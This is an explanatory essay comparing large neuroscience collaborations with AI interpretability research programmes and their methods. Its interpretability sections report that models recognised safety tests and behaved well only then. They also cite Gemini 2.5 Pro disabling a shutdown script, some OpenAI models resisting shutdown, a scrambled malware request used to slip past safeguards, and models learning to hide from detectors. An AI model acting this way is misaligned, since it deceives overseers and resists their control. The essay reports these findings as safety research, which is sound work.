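### The critics build their own project

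Zachary Mainen had helped to organise the open letter, and Alexandre Pouget had signed it. They and Michael Häusser of University College London proposed a different kind of big neuroscience in *A better way to crack the brain* (2016). They wanted a group of laboratories to choose a single brain function, bring experimenters and theorists together, use the same tools and methods, share their data, and find new ways to give people credit. Medical Xpress' *Neuroscientists call for deep collaboration to 'crack' the human brain* (2016) describes these principles.

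Frégnac and Laurent had rejected the idea that the HBP was "a CERN for the brain". Mainen and his colleagues took the comparison seriously, but borrowed only the way physicists govern themselves. Their model was ATLAS, an experiment at CERN with about 3,000 scientists that helped to discover the Higgs boson.

The result was the International Brain Laboratory (IBL). *An International Laboratory for Systems and Computational Neuroscience* (Abbott, Angelaki and colleagues, 2017) introduced it as a collaboration of 21 laboratories. Peter Dayan, another signatory of the open letter, was among the founders. The founders hoped to develop "a unified brain-wide theory of a complex behavior", an ambitious goal, but admitted that nobody could fully specify the end point in advance.

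The IBL began with about $14 million from the Wellcome Trust and the Simons Foundation, according to Physics Today's *Neuroscientists network to study the whole brain* (2018). That is about 2% of what the HBP spent. The money paid for one postdoctoral researcher or student in each group, plus equipment and some travel. It made up 5% to 25% of the lead scientists' funding, so they could leave the project without closing their laboratories.

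The founders first planned to study how mice forage for food and water, but they settled on a simpler task. A mouse sees a striped pattern on the left or right of a screen and turns a Lego wheel with its front paws to bring the pattern to the middle. It gets a drop of water if it is right, and a burst of noise and a short wait if it is wrong. On some trials the pattern is invisible and the mouse has to guess. But in blocks of 20 to 100 trials, the pattern is on one side 80% of the time, so a mouse that notices this can guess better than chance.

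Every experimental laboratory in the IBL was supposed to use the same equipment, software, training and rewards. The IBL was more uniform in this respect than the HBP had ever been. Its members worked on one task under one plan, with less freedom than scientists usually want. Häusser told Physics Today that neuroscientists have a reputation for being reluctant to share their data.

They made decisions by consent. Anyone could object to a proposal and suggest a change, but the group could go ahead without everyone being enthusiastic. This was slower than having a director decide. Ilana Witten, one of the founders, said that people can work faster alone, but she expected standard methods to be useful later.

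### Ten laboratories aim for the same spot

The IBL first had to find out whether its laboratories could get the same results. In an earlier study, 140 mice trained in seven laboratories had behaved very similarly, but brain recordings were harder to reproduce.

For *Reproducibility of in vivo electrophysiological measurements in mice* (2025), Banga, Benson and colleagues asked ten laboratories to insert a Neuropixels probe at the same point in the brain while mice performed the task. The planned route passed through the visual cortex, the hippocampus and the thalamus. The team called a measurement reproducible if an analyst could not use it to identify the laboratory that made it.

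The laboratories made 121 recordings, and the team kept 82. It dropped 18 because equipment had failed or nobody could reconstruct where the probe had gone. It dropped another 16 because of noise or other technical faults, and five because the mouse had done too few trials.

On average, the probes entered the brain 0.36 millimetres from the planned point, which is far enough in a mouse to miss a small target. No laboratory was significantly worse than the others. These misses probably happened because experimenters navigate by landmarks on the skull, which don't line up perfectly with the brain underneath.

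Basic measurements, such as how often neurons fired, mostly agreed across laboratories. Tests of what the neurons responded to were less reliable. In one part of the thalamus, one laboratory found no average change in firing when the mice began to move, while another found a large, consistent change. The team looked for a simple cause, such as differences in the animals' behaviour, but couldn't find one.

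The results were better when the researchers described each neuron by its responses to many parts of the task at once. A computer program could then tell which brain region a neuron came from but could not identify the laboratory better than chance.

The study had no comparison group of laboratories using their own methods, so it can't show how much the common equipment helped. Banga and colleagues see their results as an upper limit on how well findings in the wider literature are likely to reproduce. The results also support an early objection to the HBP, whose leaders planned to combine data that many laboratories had collected under different conditions. If ten laboratories with identical equipment sometimes get different results from the same spot in the brain, data from hundreds with different equipment will be much harder to combine.

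### A map of one decision

The IBL's main result came eight years after its founding. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) combined recordings from 139 mice in 12 laboratories, with 699 probe insertions reaching 279 brain areas. The founders had calculated that fewer than 100 insertions could cover the brain, but the finished project repeated each one in at least two laboratories.

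The paper's abstract gives a total of 621,733 neurons, which includes signals that the software could not separate into single cells. Of these, 75,708 (12%) were clearly isolated neurons, still a very large number for one experiment. Anne Churchland, another founder, told Physics Today that she had once recorded 75 neurons in three years.

Only about 0.5% of neurons responded differently depending on which side the picture was on, after the researchers accounted for other parts of the task. About 4% reflected the mouse's choice in the tenth of a second before it moved the wheel. Signals related to reward appeared almost everywhere, and the researchers could estimate the wheel's speed from activity in 163 of 201 areas.

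Signals about choice appeared in the hindbrain and cerebellum as well as in the cortex, and at about the same time. Researchers who study decisions have concentrated on the cortex and a few other areas, so they could have missed this by recording one region at a time. Meshulam and colleagues concluded that a small set of brain systems could not account for the behaviour.

The Champalimaud Foundation (2025), whose Lisbon institute was one of the 12 laboratories, described decision signals "lighting up almost the entire brain", but a neuron can carry information about a choice without helping to make it. The experiment did not switch off any neurons to test whether they contributed to the choice. Many of the reward signals probably came from licking, and most brain activity had no detectable connection with the task.

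The IBL has not produced its unified theory. Meshulam and colleagues call their analysis an "initial appraisal" and offer the data as a starting point for others. But the founders had also set a nearer, five-to-ten-year goal of mapping activity across the brain during one decision, and they met it. The HBP's mediators had to ask for similar goals in 2015, when the project had already been damaged.

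### What the members learned about working together

In 2026 Bayer, Birman and colleagues published *20 lessons in team science* in *Neuron*. Several project members discuss the lessons in the Simons Foundation's *The Science of Team Science* (2026). The foundation paid for much of the project and wants to promote this way of working, but the members are fairly open about what went wrong.

Equal rules did not give everyone in the IBL equal influence. The IBL added anonymous surveys and gave voting rights to representatives of its staff and researchers, but Churchland still thought it needed to do more to stop "a few loud, strongly opinionated voices" from dominating.

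Sharing credit was also difficult. Young scientists need first-author papers, and a paper with dozens of contributors can have very few first authors. The IBL let them lead their own smaller projects alongside the shared one. Hannah Bayer, its former executive director, thought these projects were necessary but regretted that employers gave the team's work so little recognition.

The project also needed far more engineering than a normal laboratory. It started with three software engineers and later had between nine and 12. The Simons Foundation's accounts differ on the later number, and its *Why We Need Computation to Understand the Brain* (2026) gives the larger figure. Popular analysis programs that worked on a few recordings failed on some of the IBL's, so the engineers had to build new ones and test them on more varied data.

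A small error could spread to all 12 laboratories in the collaboration, whereas an error in a laboratory working alone would stay there. In one case, a few milliseconds disappeared from the data every second. Dozens of automatic checks missed the problem, and somebody found it by looking at the recordings.

These lessons come from members of one project, so they are closer to good advice than to evidence that consent or voting rights caused its success. They do show that shared control took work and money, so the HBP could not have fixed its problems just by adding seats to a board.

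### Why large projects end up making datasets

Adrienne Fairhall, a computational neuroscientist at the University of Washington, had anticipated the IBL's difficulty. Her 2021 article discusses an older example of big neuroscience, the Allen Institute, which Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up in 2003 with $100 million. The institute first made atlases of the brain, which thousands of papers have cited. Allen then wanted it to solve a scientific problem, so in 2012 it began a project to explain how the mouse sees, starting from the types of cell in the visual system.

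By 2021 the institute had the best description yet of those cells and a large public database of how they respond, but it still couldn't explain how the cells produce perception. Fairhall thinks large projects tend towards results like these because they are "safe" and people can count the progress. A question such as how vision works tends to grow as researchers learn more, so a project that pursues it has no obvious end.

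A large project that does pursue one question must fix its methods early to make its data comparable. It then can't easily follow up a surprising result or switch to better equipment. Fairhall also worried that people who work together for years on one plan would start to think alike.

The IBL's map supports her point about equipment. Of its 699 insertions, 695 used first-generation Neuropixels probes and four used a newer design. The founders had also planned to film neurons in the cortex and track neuromodulators, but the 2025 map uses only the probe recordings. The project's purpose was to compare recordings, and changing the equipment halfway through would have made that harder.

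Fairhall's analysis explains a similarity between the HBP and BRAIN better than it explains their differences. The HBP ended with an atlas and an online platform, and BRAIN's largest early project was a census of cells. All these projects promised some kind of explanation but were better at producing resources than explanations.

Her solution is a shared observatory, which others had proposed before her. Astronomers apply for time on a large telescope rather than each building one. In a brain observatory, a central staff would train the animals, perform the surgery, make the recordings and prepare the data. Outside scientists would propose what the animals should do and where to record, and would interpret the results. Each experiment would also add to a public database.

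This would keep the advantages of standard methods without tying everyone to one question. A scientist with a good idea would not need an expensive laboratory, and the staff could update the equipment between experiments. The Allen Institute began a limited version called OpenScope in 2018, but proposals had to concern vision and fit the institute's existing methods.

That restriction would be hard to avoid fully. An observatory works best for questions that suit its equipment, and somebody has to decide which proposals get time on it. If the same few people always decide, the result could be the groupthink that Fairhall wants to prevent. The observatory would also need steady funding between experiments, which neither EBRAINS nor the BRAIN Initiative has had.

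Scientists are already trying parts of the idea. The Transmitter describes a network of researchers in the United States and Europe who used a shared document and weekly meetings to study how the cortex predicts what comes next. They first reviewed the existing theories and experiments, and found that researchers had often assumed a single mechanism where there may be several.

The IBL has moved in a similar direction. Now that its map is complete, it has become a central team that supports separate projects with outside partners. Unlike Fairhall's observatory, it brings its expertise to the partners' laboratories and doesn't require them to use its equipment.

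### Which explanations survive

The four projects differ in too many ways for a clean test, but comparing them does weaken some of the explanations.

| | HBP before its reform | BRAIN Initiative | Graphene Flagship | IBL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who controlled the plan | Three directors | NIH, with outside advisers | A board of all subproject leaders | The members, by consent |
| Main funder | EU computing directorate | US biomedical agency | EU computing directorate | Two private foundations |
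| Money | About €1 billion promised | About $4 billion over ten years | About €1 billion promised | About $14 million to start |
| Goals people could check along the way | Few for the simulation | Many for the tools | Working products | One map |
| Revolt by its own field | Yes | No | No | No |

The concentration of power best explains the revolt. Many neuroscientists had joined the HBP despite doubting the simulation, and they rebelled only when three directors cut part of the project without their agreement. The graphene project and the IBL both shared power and had no revolt. I am fairly confident in this explanation, but not certain, because neither project faced the same conditions as the HBP. Graphene researchers could work on separate products. The IBL was small and used private money, so scientists outside it had little reason to fear for their grants.

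A project can work with a single plan, since the IBL's plan was stricter than the HBP's. The IBL's members had helped write their plan and could expect to finish the first part of it. But relying on one vision may still have hurt the HBP's results. Its atlas and epilepsy model, which were among its best work, did not depend on Markram's cell-by-cell simulation. If the HBP had backed more ideas from the start, it might have found more successes like these.

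Open planning probably helped BRAIN, because it let researchers in a divided field argue before NIH had spent most of the money. The graphene project was chosen through the same secret process as the HBP but had no revolt, so secrecy alone does not explain the revolt against the HBP. Nor does oversight by the computing directorate, which both projects shared. The directorate may have made the HBP's problems worse by treating neuroscience as a branch of information technology, but this is one of the weaker explanations.

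An ambitious promise seems to be much less dangerous when people can see some progress before it comes due, so the promises mattered in a narrower way than critics often suggest. BRAIN's planners promised a mechanistic understanding of the mind, and the IBL's founders promised a theory of a whole behaviour. Neither group has delivered, but this hasn't caused a scandal. Both had also set goals that they could reach along the way, whereas Markram had promised a particular machine by a particular date.

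Markram's personality is the hardest factor to separate from the rest. His confidence helped win the money, and the HBP's structure then gave him unusual power to act on it. But the project's disputes continued after he lost his leadership position, and in 2023 Frégnac still found its work fragmented. A different leader might have avoided the revolt but still not solved the scientific problem.

Money remains a strong explanation for the difference in results, as opposed to the revolt, and nobody has ruled it out. The IBL shows that a project can achieve a lot on a small budget once good tools exist. But other funders had paid to develop its probes and the brain atlas it used, and most of its laboratories' income came from other grants.

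## Large programmes in AI interpretability and their goals

Interpretability researchers disagree about what a large programme should try to do. Supporters of ambitious interpretability want to reverse-engineer most or all of what an AI model computes. Supporters of pragmatic interpretability want to use partial understanding for specific tasks, such as catching a model that behaves well only during tests, and to measure whether that understanding helps. Funders now receive both kinds of request, often from people who use the same tools.

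### Who pays for the research

No interpretability programme appears to be as large as the HBP or the BRAIN Initiative. The podcast host Robert Wiblin says the field grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. Many of the best-known researchers work for AI companies, which don't publish what they spend on interpretability. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which helped to audit one of the company's leading models, had only five members, according to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

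If the field has 500 researchers and each costs $300,000 a year, the annual total is about $150 million, roughly a third of BRAIN's 2026 budget. Both the headcount and the cost per researcher are guesses, and the total leaves out computing, which can be expensive.

Outside the large companies, the biggest sums have gone to Goodfire, a start-up that announced $50 million from investors, including Anthropic, in April 2025 and another $150 million in February 2026. Goodfire's *On optimism for interpretability* rejects the idea that AI has to be a black box and says the company can build the tools to design models deliberately. Its investors will also expect it to make money.

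Public and charitable funders have announced smaller amounts:

- The US National Science Foundation awarded $9 million for the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a shared service run from Northeastern University. It lets researchers experiment on the insides of open models that are too large for their own computers.
- The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended a programme on interpretability, control and robustness, led by the Pentagon's research funder. The plan gave no budget.
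- Britain's AI Security Institute launched its Alignment Project in the same month with £15 million, in grants of up to £1 million. Interpretability is one of many subjects it covers.
- Open Philanthropy, a US funder, said in February 2025 that it expected to spend about $40 million on technical safety research in 21 areas, several of them in interpretability.

These are initial announcements, and actual spending may differ. The three that include a sum total roughly $70 million, about a tenth of what the HBP spent, and much of the $70 million will fund safety research other than interpretability.

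Governments renewed the brain programmes' funding in stages, but a company can redirect its interpretability team at any time, as Google DeepMind did in 2025.

### Sparse autoencoders

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, with no labels to show what they mean.

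The obvious first step in interpreting a model is to find out what each artificial neuron responds to, but most respond to a jumble of unrelated things. Researchers think this happens because of superposition, in which a model stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept across many neurons.

A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the concepts again:

1. Researchers run the model on a large amount of text and record the activations at one layer.
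2. An encoder, which is a small neural network, converts each record into a much longer list, with one number for each of up to millions of "features". Training pushes nearly all of these numbers to zero.
3. A decoder rebuilds the original record from the few features that are active. Each feature has its own fixed pattern of activations, and the decoder adds these patterns together in proportion to how active the features are.
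4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder until the rebuilt record is close to the original and uses few features.

In a simple version, training minimises

|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

where x is the recorded activity, x̂ is the rebuilt version, and f₁, f₂ and so on are the activities of the features. The first part penalises errors and the second penalises using many features. A larger λ gives a simpler description but a less accurate one.

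The formula does not require a feature to mean anything to a person. Researchers look at the passages that activate a feature most strongly and name it, or ask another AI model to do so. They can then turn the feature up and see how the model's output changes. When Anthropic did this with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model began to mention the bridge in unrelated conversations.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reported in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that the company had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. He thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, so the 30 million would be at most about 3% of the total.

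It isn't clear that a model has a fixed total number of features. A larger autoencoder often splits one feature into several narrower ones, much as the number of cell types in the mouse atlas depended on how finely its makers divided them. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also warns in its subtitle that autoencoders can function well without finding reproducible features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) questions the tests used to compare autoencoders, and cites earlier work in which autoencoders trained on the same data learned different features. If two laboratories can get different lists of features from one model, each list partly reflects the autoencoder that produced it.

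### Circuit tracing

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) presented Anthropic's method for tracing the steps a model takes from a question to an answer, which a list of features doesn't show. The method uses a cross-layer transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder. An autoencoder rebuilds the activity at one point in the model, whereas a transcoder imitates a calculation the model performs. The cross-layer transcoder's features read the activity at one layer and predict what the model's blocks of neurons will produce at that layer and all later ones.

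Researchers then trace one answer at a time:

1. They build a stand-in for the model, in which the transcoder's features replace the blocks of neurons.
2. They copy the model's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens, and hold them fixed. They also add a correction wherever the stand-in's activity differs from the original's. For this one prompt, the stand-in now gives exactly the same output as the model.
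3. They calculate how strongly each active feature drives each later one, by multiplying its activity by the weight of the connection. If a "Texas" feature had an activity of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, it would contribute 2.
4. They remove the features and connections that hardly affect the answer, and group similar features by hand. The result is a diagram called an attribution graph.
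5. They go back to the real model, suppress or swap some of the features, and check whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. The researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to produce "Austin". It also showed a shortcut that skipped Texas. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

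They also asked the model for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model began the second line, and suppressing them changed the ending. The model had prepared its rhyme in advance, even though it produces one token at a time. The team found such features in about half of the poems it examined.

The swap from Texas to California is good evidence because it changed the real model, not just the stand-in. It resembles testing the fly simulation's predictions in living flies.

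Other groups can use the method. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for tracing circuits in popular open models. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts the graphs, has published replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire and two non-profit groups.

### How much of a model the graphs explain

No single number says how much of a model's behaviour these methods account for. Anthropic's two papers give several partial answers:

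| What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Prompts for which a graph gave them satisfying insight (Claude 3.5 Haiku) | About a quarter |
| Next tokens that the stand-in predicted as the model did, without corrections (an 18-layer research model) | 50% |
| Error in the transcoder's copy of the activity (Claude 3.5 Haiku) | 21.7% |
| Influence on one answer that they could trace back to the prompt (an example graph) | 61% |
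| Correlation between the predicted and actual effects of one feature on another | 0.72 |

The figure of a quarter is only a rough guide, because the researchers judged for themselves what counted as satisfying insight. Lindsey and colleagues add that even their successful graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The 50% comes from a fairly hard test, because the team left out tokens the model had predicted with high confidence. The correlation of 0.72 shows that the graphs predict real effects quite well, but they are much less accurate for effects many layers later.

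The fixed attention patterns cause many of the failures. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph showed that the model answered "B" by copying the letter beside the right answer. It didn't show the interesting part, which was how the model identified 1945 as the right answer.

In another test, the researchers asked the model to write malware, scrambling the spelling of the request to get past its safeguards. The model refused. When they tried to trace why, the part of the graph for the scrambled words consisted almost entirely of correction terms, which nobody can interpret. This is a serious weakness for a safety tool, because attackers deliberately choose unusual inputs.

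Keller and Eisenmann concluded in their July 2026 review, *Understanding Large Language Models*, that such methods were still far from explaining everything language models do.

### Amodei's goal for 2027

In April 2025, a month after the circuit-tracing papers, Amodei gave Anthropic the most specific target in the field. He wrote that interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He wanted something like a brain scan that would show whether a model tended to lie, seek power or give in to users who try to trick it.

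Amodei argued that outside tests prove little, because a deceptive model would try to behave well while people were watching. He compared testing such a model to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. He also expected AI systems equal to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" as early as 2026 or 2027, and thought it unacceptable to rely on them without knowing how they work. He therefore asked other companies to spend more on interpretability, and governments to make developers disclose how they use it. He opposed making the scans compulsory because the methods were too immature for a law to specify.

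The target was more ambitious than his forecast in the same essay, where he said he would bet strongly on a reliable scan for very advanced AI within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035.

"Most model problems" is also hard to check, because nobody has a complete list of a model's problems. Anthropic has partly got around this with an exercise in which a "red team" trained a fault into a model and several "blue teams" tried to find it. More than one succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. But Google DeepMind's researchers pointed out that the blue teams in this kind of exercise had a dataset containing some obviously suspicious training documents. A team could succeed largely by searching that dataset well, and a real fault might not come with such documents.

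Anthropic's later work partly answers this criticism. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model. One copy describes a record of the model's activity in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activity from those words alone. Training rewards descriptions that let the second copy rebuild the activity accurately. AI agents could use these descriptions to find the cause of a planted fault without seeing the model's training data.

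The descriptions recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in activity at one layer, which is not the same as explaining that share of the model's behaviour. The training does not require the descriptions to be true, and some included plainly false details, such as the name of a king who did not appear in the text. The researchers learned to trust recurring themes more than single claims.

Even so, the method has helped with real faults. An early pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had inferred the user was a Russian speaker, which led the team to training examples whose questions had been translated into English but whose answers had not. The method also found cases in which the model seemed to suspect a test without saying so.

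By early December 2026, Anthropic did not appear to have shown that its tools catch most problems in any model. It now describes its team's goal, with no date, as explaining models' behaviour and using the explanations to find problems that are hard to see from outside. Its methods have also moved away from explaining mechanisms. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says that the outputs of sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs "don't speak for themselves". A written description of a model's activity is much easier to use, but it covers what the activity seems to be about, not how the model produced it.

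### The case against studying mechanisms

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott replied to Amodei within weeks in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They argued that models are complex systems, like the weather, which nobody forecasts by following every molecule. They said researchers should start from large patterns and work down.

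They also thought the goal might be self-contradictory. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, and a person can keep perhaps a paragraph in mind, which is about a billion times smaller. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they wrote, its makers might not have needed such a large model. A shorter explanation also has to omit details, and these will tend to include the rare cases in which models are most dangerous.

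This is a strong argument against explaining a whole model in a paragraph, but few researchers are trying to do that. An explanation of one answer can be short even if the model is huge, as the Dallas example shows. Researchers can also search a long explanation without memorising it, as biologists do with the mouse atlas. The point about rare cases, such as the scrambled malware request, is harder to answer.

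Hendrycks and Hiscott also argued from the field's record. One popular method highlighted the parts of a picture that supposedly influenced a model's output, but it gave nearly the same result after researchers set some of the model's layers to random values. A neuron in another model seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers tried a different set of sentences. Google DeepMind spent months studying one behaviour of a 70-billion-parameter model and found only a partial explanation, which worked less well when the format of the question changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott called the field's returns "roughly nonexistent" and wanted funders to scale the work down.

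That judgment was too harsh even in 2025. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, from Stanford, lists cases in which studying a model's internals led to better models, including improved image classifiers. The Opus 4.6 audit has since added another case, in which engineers could trace a fault to its source. These results are useful but local, and none comes close to a full account of a large model.

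Hendrycks and Hiscott preferred representation engineering, which finds the overall pattern of activity that goes with a trait such as honesty, then strengthens or weakens it. Hendrycks helped to develop this approach, so he had a stake in the argument. But the argument gained some support when the best-known success of the following months used a very similar method.

### Google DeepMind's change of plan

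That success came from Lindsey's group at Anthropic. When the company ran its usual safety tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model misbehaved 0% of the time. It had become good at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. The researchers recorded the model's activity on a prompt saying it was in a test and on one saying it was talking to a real user. They subtracted the difference from the model's activity during the safety tests, and the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%.

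The 8% figure calls for some caution because the subtracted pattern might have contained something besides awareness of tests. If so, subtracting it could have caused the misbehaviour instead of revealing it. Google DeepMind's team considered this possibility but thought it unlikely.

Neel Nanda, who leads that team, built his argument for change around this case. In his December 2025 talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), he pointed out that the method needed only a single pair of prompts. Years of work on sparse autoencoders had not produced anything better for the purpose.

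His own team had spent most of 2024 on autoencoders. In the first half of the year, it worked on reducing the error in the reconstructed activity and succeeded. But nobody knew how useful a smaller error was, a problem Fairhall had warned neuroscientists about.

The team learned more by testing autoencoders on practical tasks. It had expected them to recognise unfamiliar harmful requests more reliably than simpler methods, but they mostly did not. They also did poorly at removing chosen information from a model. According to Nanda, when researchers already knew which concept they wanted, autoencoders did worse than "dumb things like steering vectors and linear probes". A steering vector is a pattern like the one Lindsey's group subtracted, and a linear probe is a simple formula trained on labelled examples to recognise a concept.

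Autoencoders did better when researchers didn't know what to look for. Researchers used them to find, for instance, that models have features for whether they recognise a person or place, and that these features affect whether the models answer a question or say they don't know. The comparison with simple methods may not be settled either. *Methodological disaster zone*, a humorous Stanford page, mentions a paper, AxBench, and a reply to it. According to their titles, AxBench reports that simple baselines beat autoencoders at steering, and the reply reports that autoencoders can win.

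Google DeepMind's team now starts with a goal that matters for the safety of future AI, then picks a "proxy task", a related test that it can run on today's models. It tries the simplest methods first. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, without examining its internals, and traced the behaviour to confusion over two conflicting instructions. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown came first, the model always complied. Other researchers later found that some OpenAI coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt, so the explanation does not cover every model.

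Researchers who explore out of curiosity get about two weeks before they have to look for a task that would test their idea. In a comment on the essay, a reader objected that nobody could have made such a plan for Newton or Darwin. The team accepted that the greatest discoveries might come from undirected work, but thought too many interpretability researchers already preferred it.

The team's favourite example, the work on Sonnet 4.5, supports simple methods and a final test better than it supports choosing the task in advance. The work began when somebody at Anthropic wondered what would happen if the model believed it was talking to real users. Lindsey told the team that he finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not much help along the way.

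Nanda has not changed his mind since. According to his profile at MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, he does less basic science and more work on real safety problems. Wiblin reports that Nanda considers the most ambitious version of the field probably dead. Nanda's team still calls full reverse-engineering "one bet among several" and doesn't want everyone to stop pursuing it.

### Gao's case for full understanding

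Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, answered within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), speaking for himself, not his team. He compared pragmatic methods to fixing software by changing settings until it works. The fix may last, but the programmer doesn't know why it works and can't tell when it will fail. Future AI will probably differ greatly from today's, so Gao wants knowledge that will still apply to it.

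Some readers added that a model trained against a simple detector could learn to hide what the detector is designed to find. Methods based on a deeper understanding of the model might be harder to evade, but nobody understands a model well enough to test this.

Gao disagrees with the pragmatists most clearly about how to measure progress. Google DeepMind's team wants researchers to test ambitious work on useful tasks. Gao thinks they can test understanding directly. In one such test, researchers write down when each feature should be active, predict its activity from the written explanation alone, and replace the real activity in the model with the predictions. If the explanations are right, the model should work as well as before. In another, they scramble every part of the model that should be irrelevant according to an explanation and check that the behaviour persists.

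Gao wrote that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest versions of these tests. He saw this as encouraging because it leaves plenty of room to improve. A funder might reasonably find it alarming, but a test that no method can pass yet at least shows how far there is to go, and researchers can use weaker versions in the meantime.

Gao's evidence of progress comes from small models. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, the parts that move information between tokens. Each head has 64 channels, for a total of more than 1,500. Gao's team has explained behaviours of similar difficulty with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison favours the newer work, because his team trained new models to be easy to understand, whereas the 2022 team had to explain an existing model. Gao expects his methods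 could extend to existing models, but this is a guess.

One critic replied that full understanding is impossible even in principle, because a person would have to rule out hidden structure everywhere in the model before trusting any answer about it. The critic still wanted the work to continue, since it might produce useful tools and might apply better to future systems. The two sides therefore disagree less about whether anyone should fund ambitious research than about how much of the field should do it.

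Another reader proposed a new laboratory that would fully explain a model with one layer, then two, then four. Gao's next goal is a completely interpretable version of GPT-1, which OpenAI released in 2018. Outsiders could check whether he had reached this goal, but GPT-1 is much smaller than the models companies now sell.

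## Which lessons carry over from brains to AI models

Researchers trying to explain GPT-1 have advantages that no neuroscientist has had. Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah listed six of them in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021). Researchers can record every unit in a model while it processes millions of inputs, then return to the same units the next day and find them unchanged. They can read the strength of every connection from a file, and they can switch off a unit or rewrite part of the network without surgery.

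Image models also reuse the same small detectors all over a picture, which leaves fewer distinct units to study. Olah estimated that the early visual stages of InceptionV1, an image model, have about 1,000 units. The first visual area of the human cortex has about 150 million neurons.

Perhaps the most useful advantage is that everyone can study the same network. Ten laboratories of the International Brain Laboratory (IBL) targeted the same point in the mouse brain, but each recorded different neurons in different animals. By contrast, Olah could tell colleagues that one numbered unit in InceptionV1 detects cars, and they could check that exact unit.

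Other differences put AI researchers at a disadvantage. A mouse will have much the same brain in ten years, but a leading AI model may be overtaken within weeks. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 28 August 2026) counted GPT-5.6-Sol among the most capable models. Six days later, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra (Willison, *GPT‑6 Astra*, 2026). If mapping a model took eight years, as the IBL's map did, hardly anybody would still be using that model by the end.

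Any laboratory can also buy mice to study, but companies own the most capable AI models and decide who can study their internals. OpenAI first released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations. OpenAI's other customers can send the model text and read its answers, but they can't record the activity of its units.

The analogy between brains and AI models is weak on measurement, where the BRAIN Initiative spent much of its money, and stronger on explanation. Keller and Eisenmann point out that researchers know how a language model's hardware works, which calculations its program performs and what its makers trained it to do, but still can't predict many of its abilities.

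### A chip with nothing hidden

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a processor from the early days of home computing. The methods did not explain the chip, even with complete access to it. An earlier team had photographed the chip's circuits and worked out the wiring of 3,510 transistors. Their simulation was accurate enough to run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and it produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second.

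Jonas and Kording forced each transistor in turn to stay on, then checked whether each game still drew its first picture.

| Games that failed | Transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

The counts add up to 3,511, one too many, but the pattern is clear. Only 186 transistors stopped exactly one game when disabled, which made them look specific to that game, though they were not.

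Other standard methods did little better. Five transistors seemed to respond to the brightness of the last dot on the screen, but none was directly involved in setting it. A statistical summary of all the activity picked out the chip's clock and the signal for switching between reading and writing memory. A method for inferring influence from timing correctly showed that the registers, which hold numbers, affect the accumulator, which collects results, but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers.

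An engineering student would explain that the chip repeatedly fetches an instruction, decodes it and carries it out, and that the circuits for each step are built from simpler circuits. None of the analyses produced that description. Jonas and Kording suggested three remedies: experiments that isolate one computation, theories about what to look for, and methods for finding parts within parts.

Some replies accepted the result but questioned how widely it applies. Benster, in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, described an experiment that Jonas and Kording had not tried. A researcher could apply voltages to one transistor to learn what it does, then study small groups, then whole circuits such as an adder. This would probably work on a chip, because engineers build chips in layers, but nobody knows whether a brain has such layers. When researchers destroyed small groups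 of neurons in young zebrafish, the fish usually still swam, but a little differently.

AI models resemble the fish more than the chip in this respect. According to AI Frontiers, a model often keeps most of its behaviour after researchers remove entire layers. A method that works on a processor might therefore fail on a language model, and vice versa.

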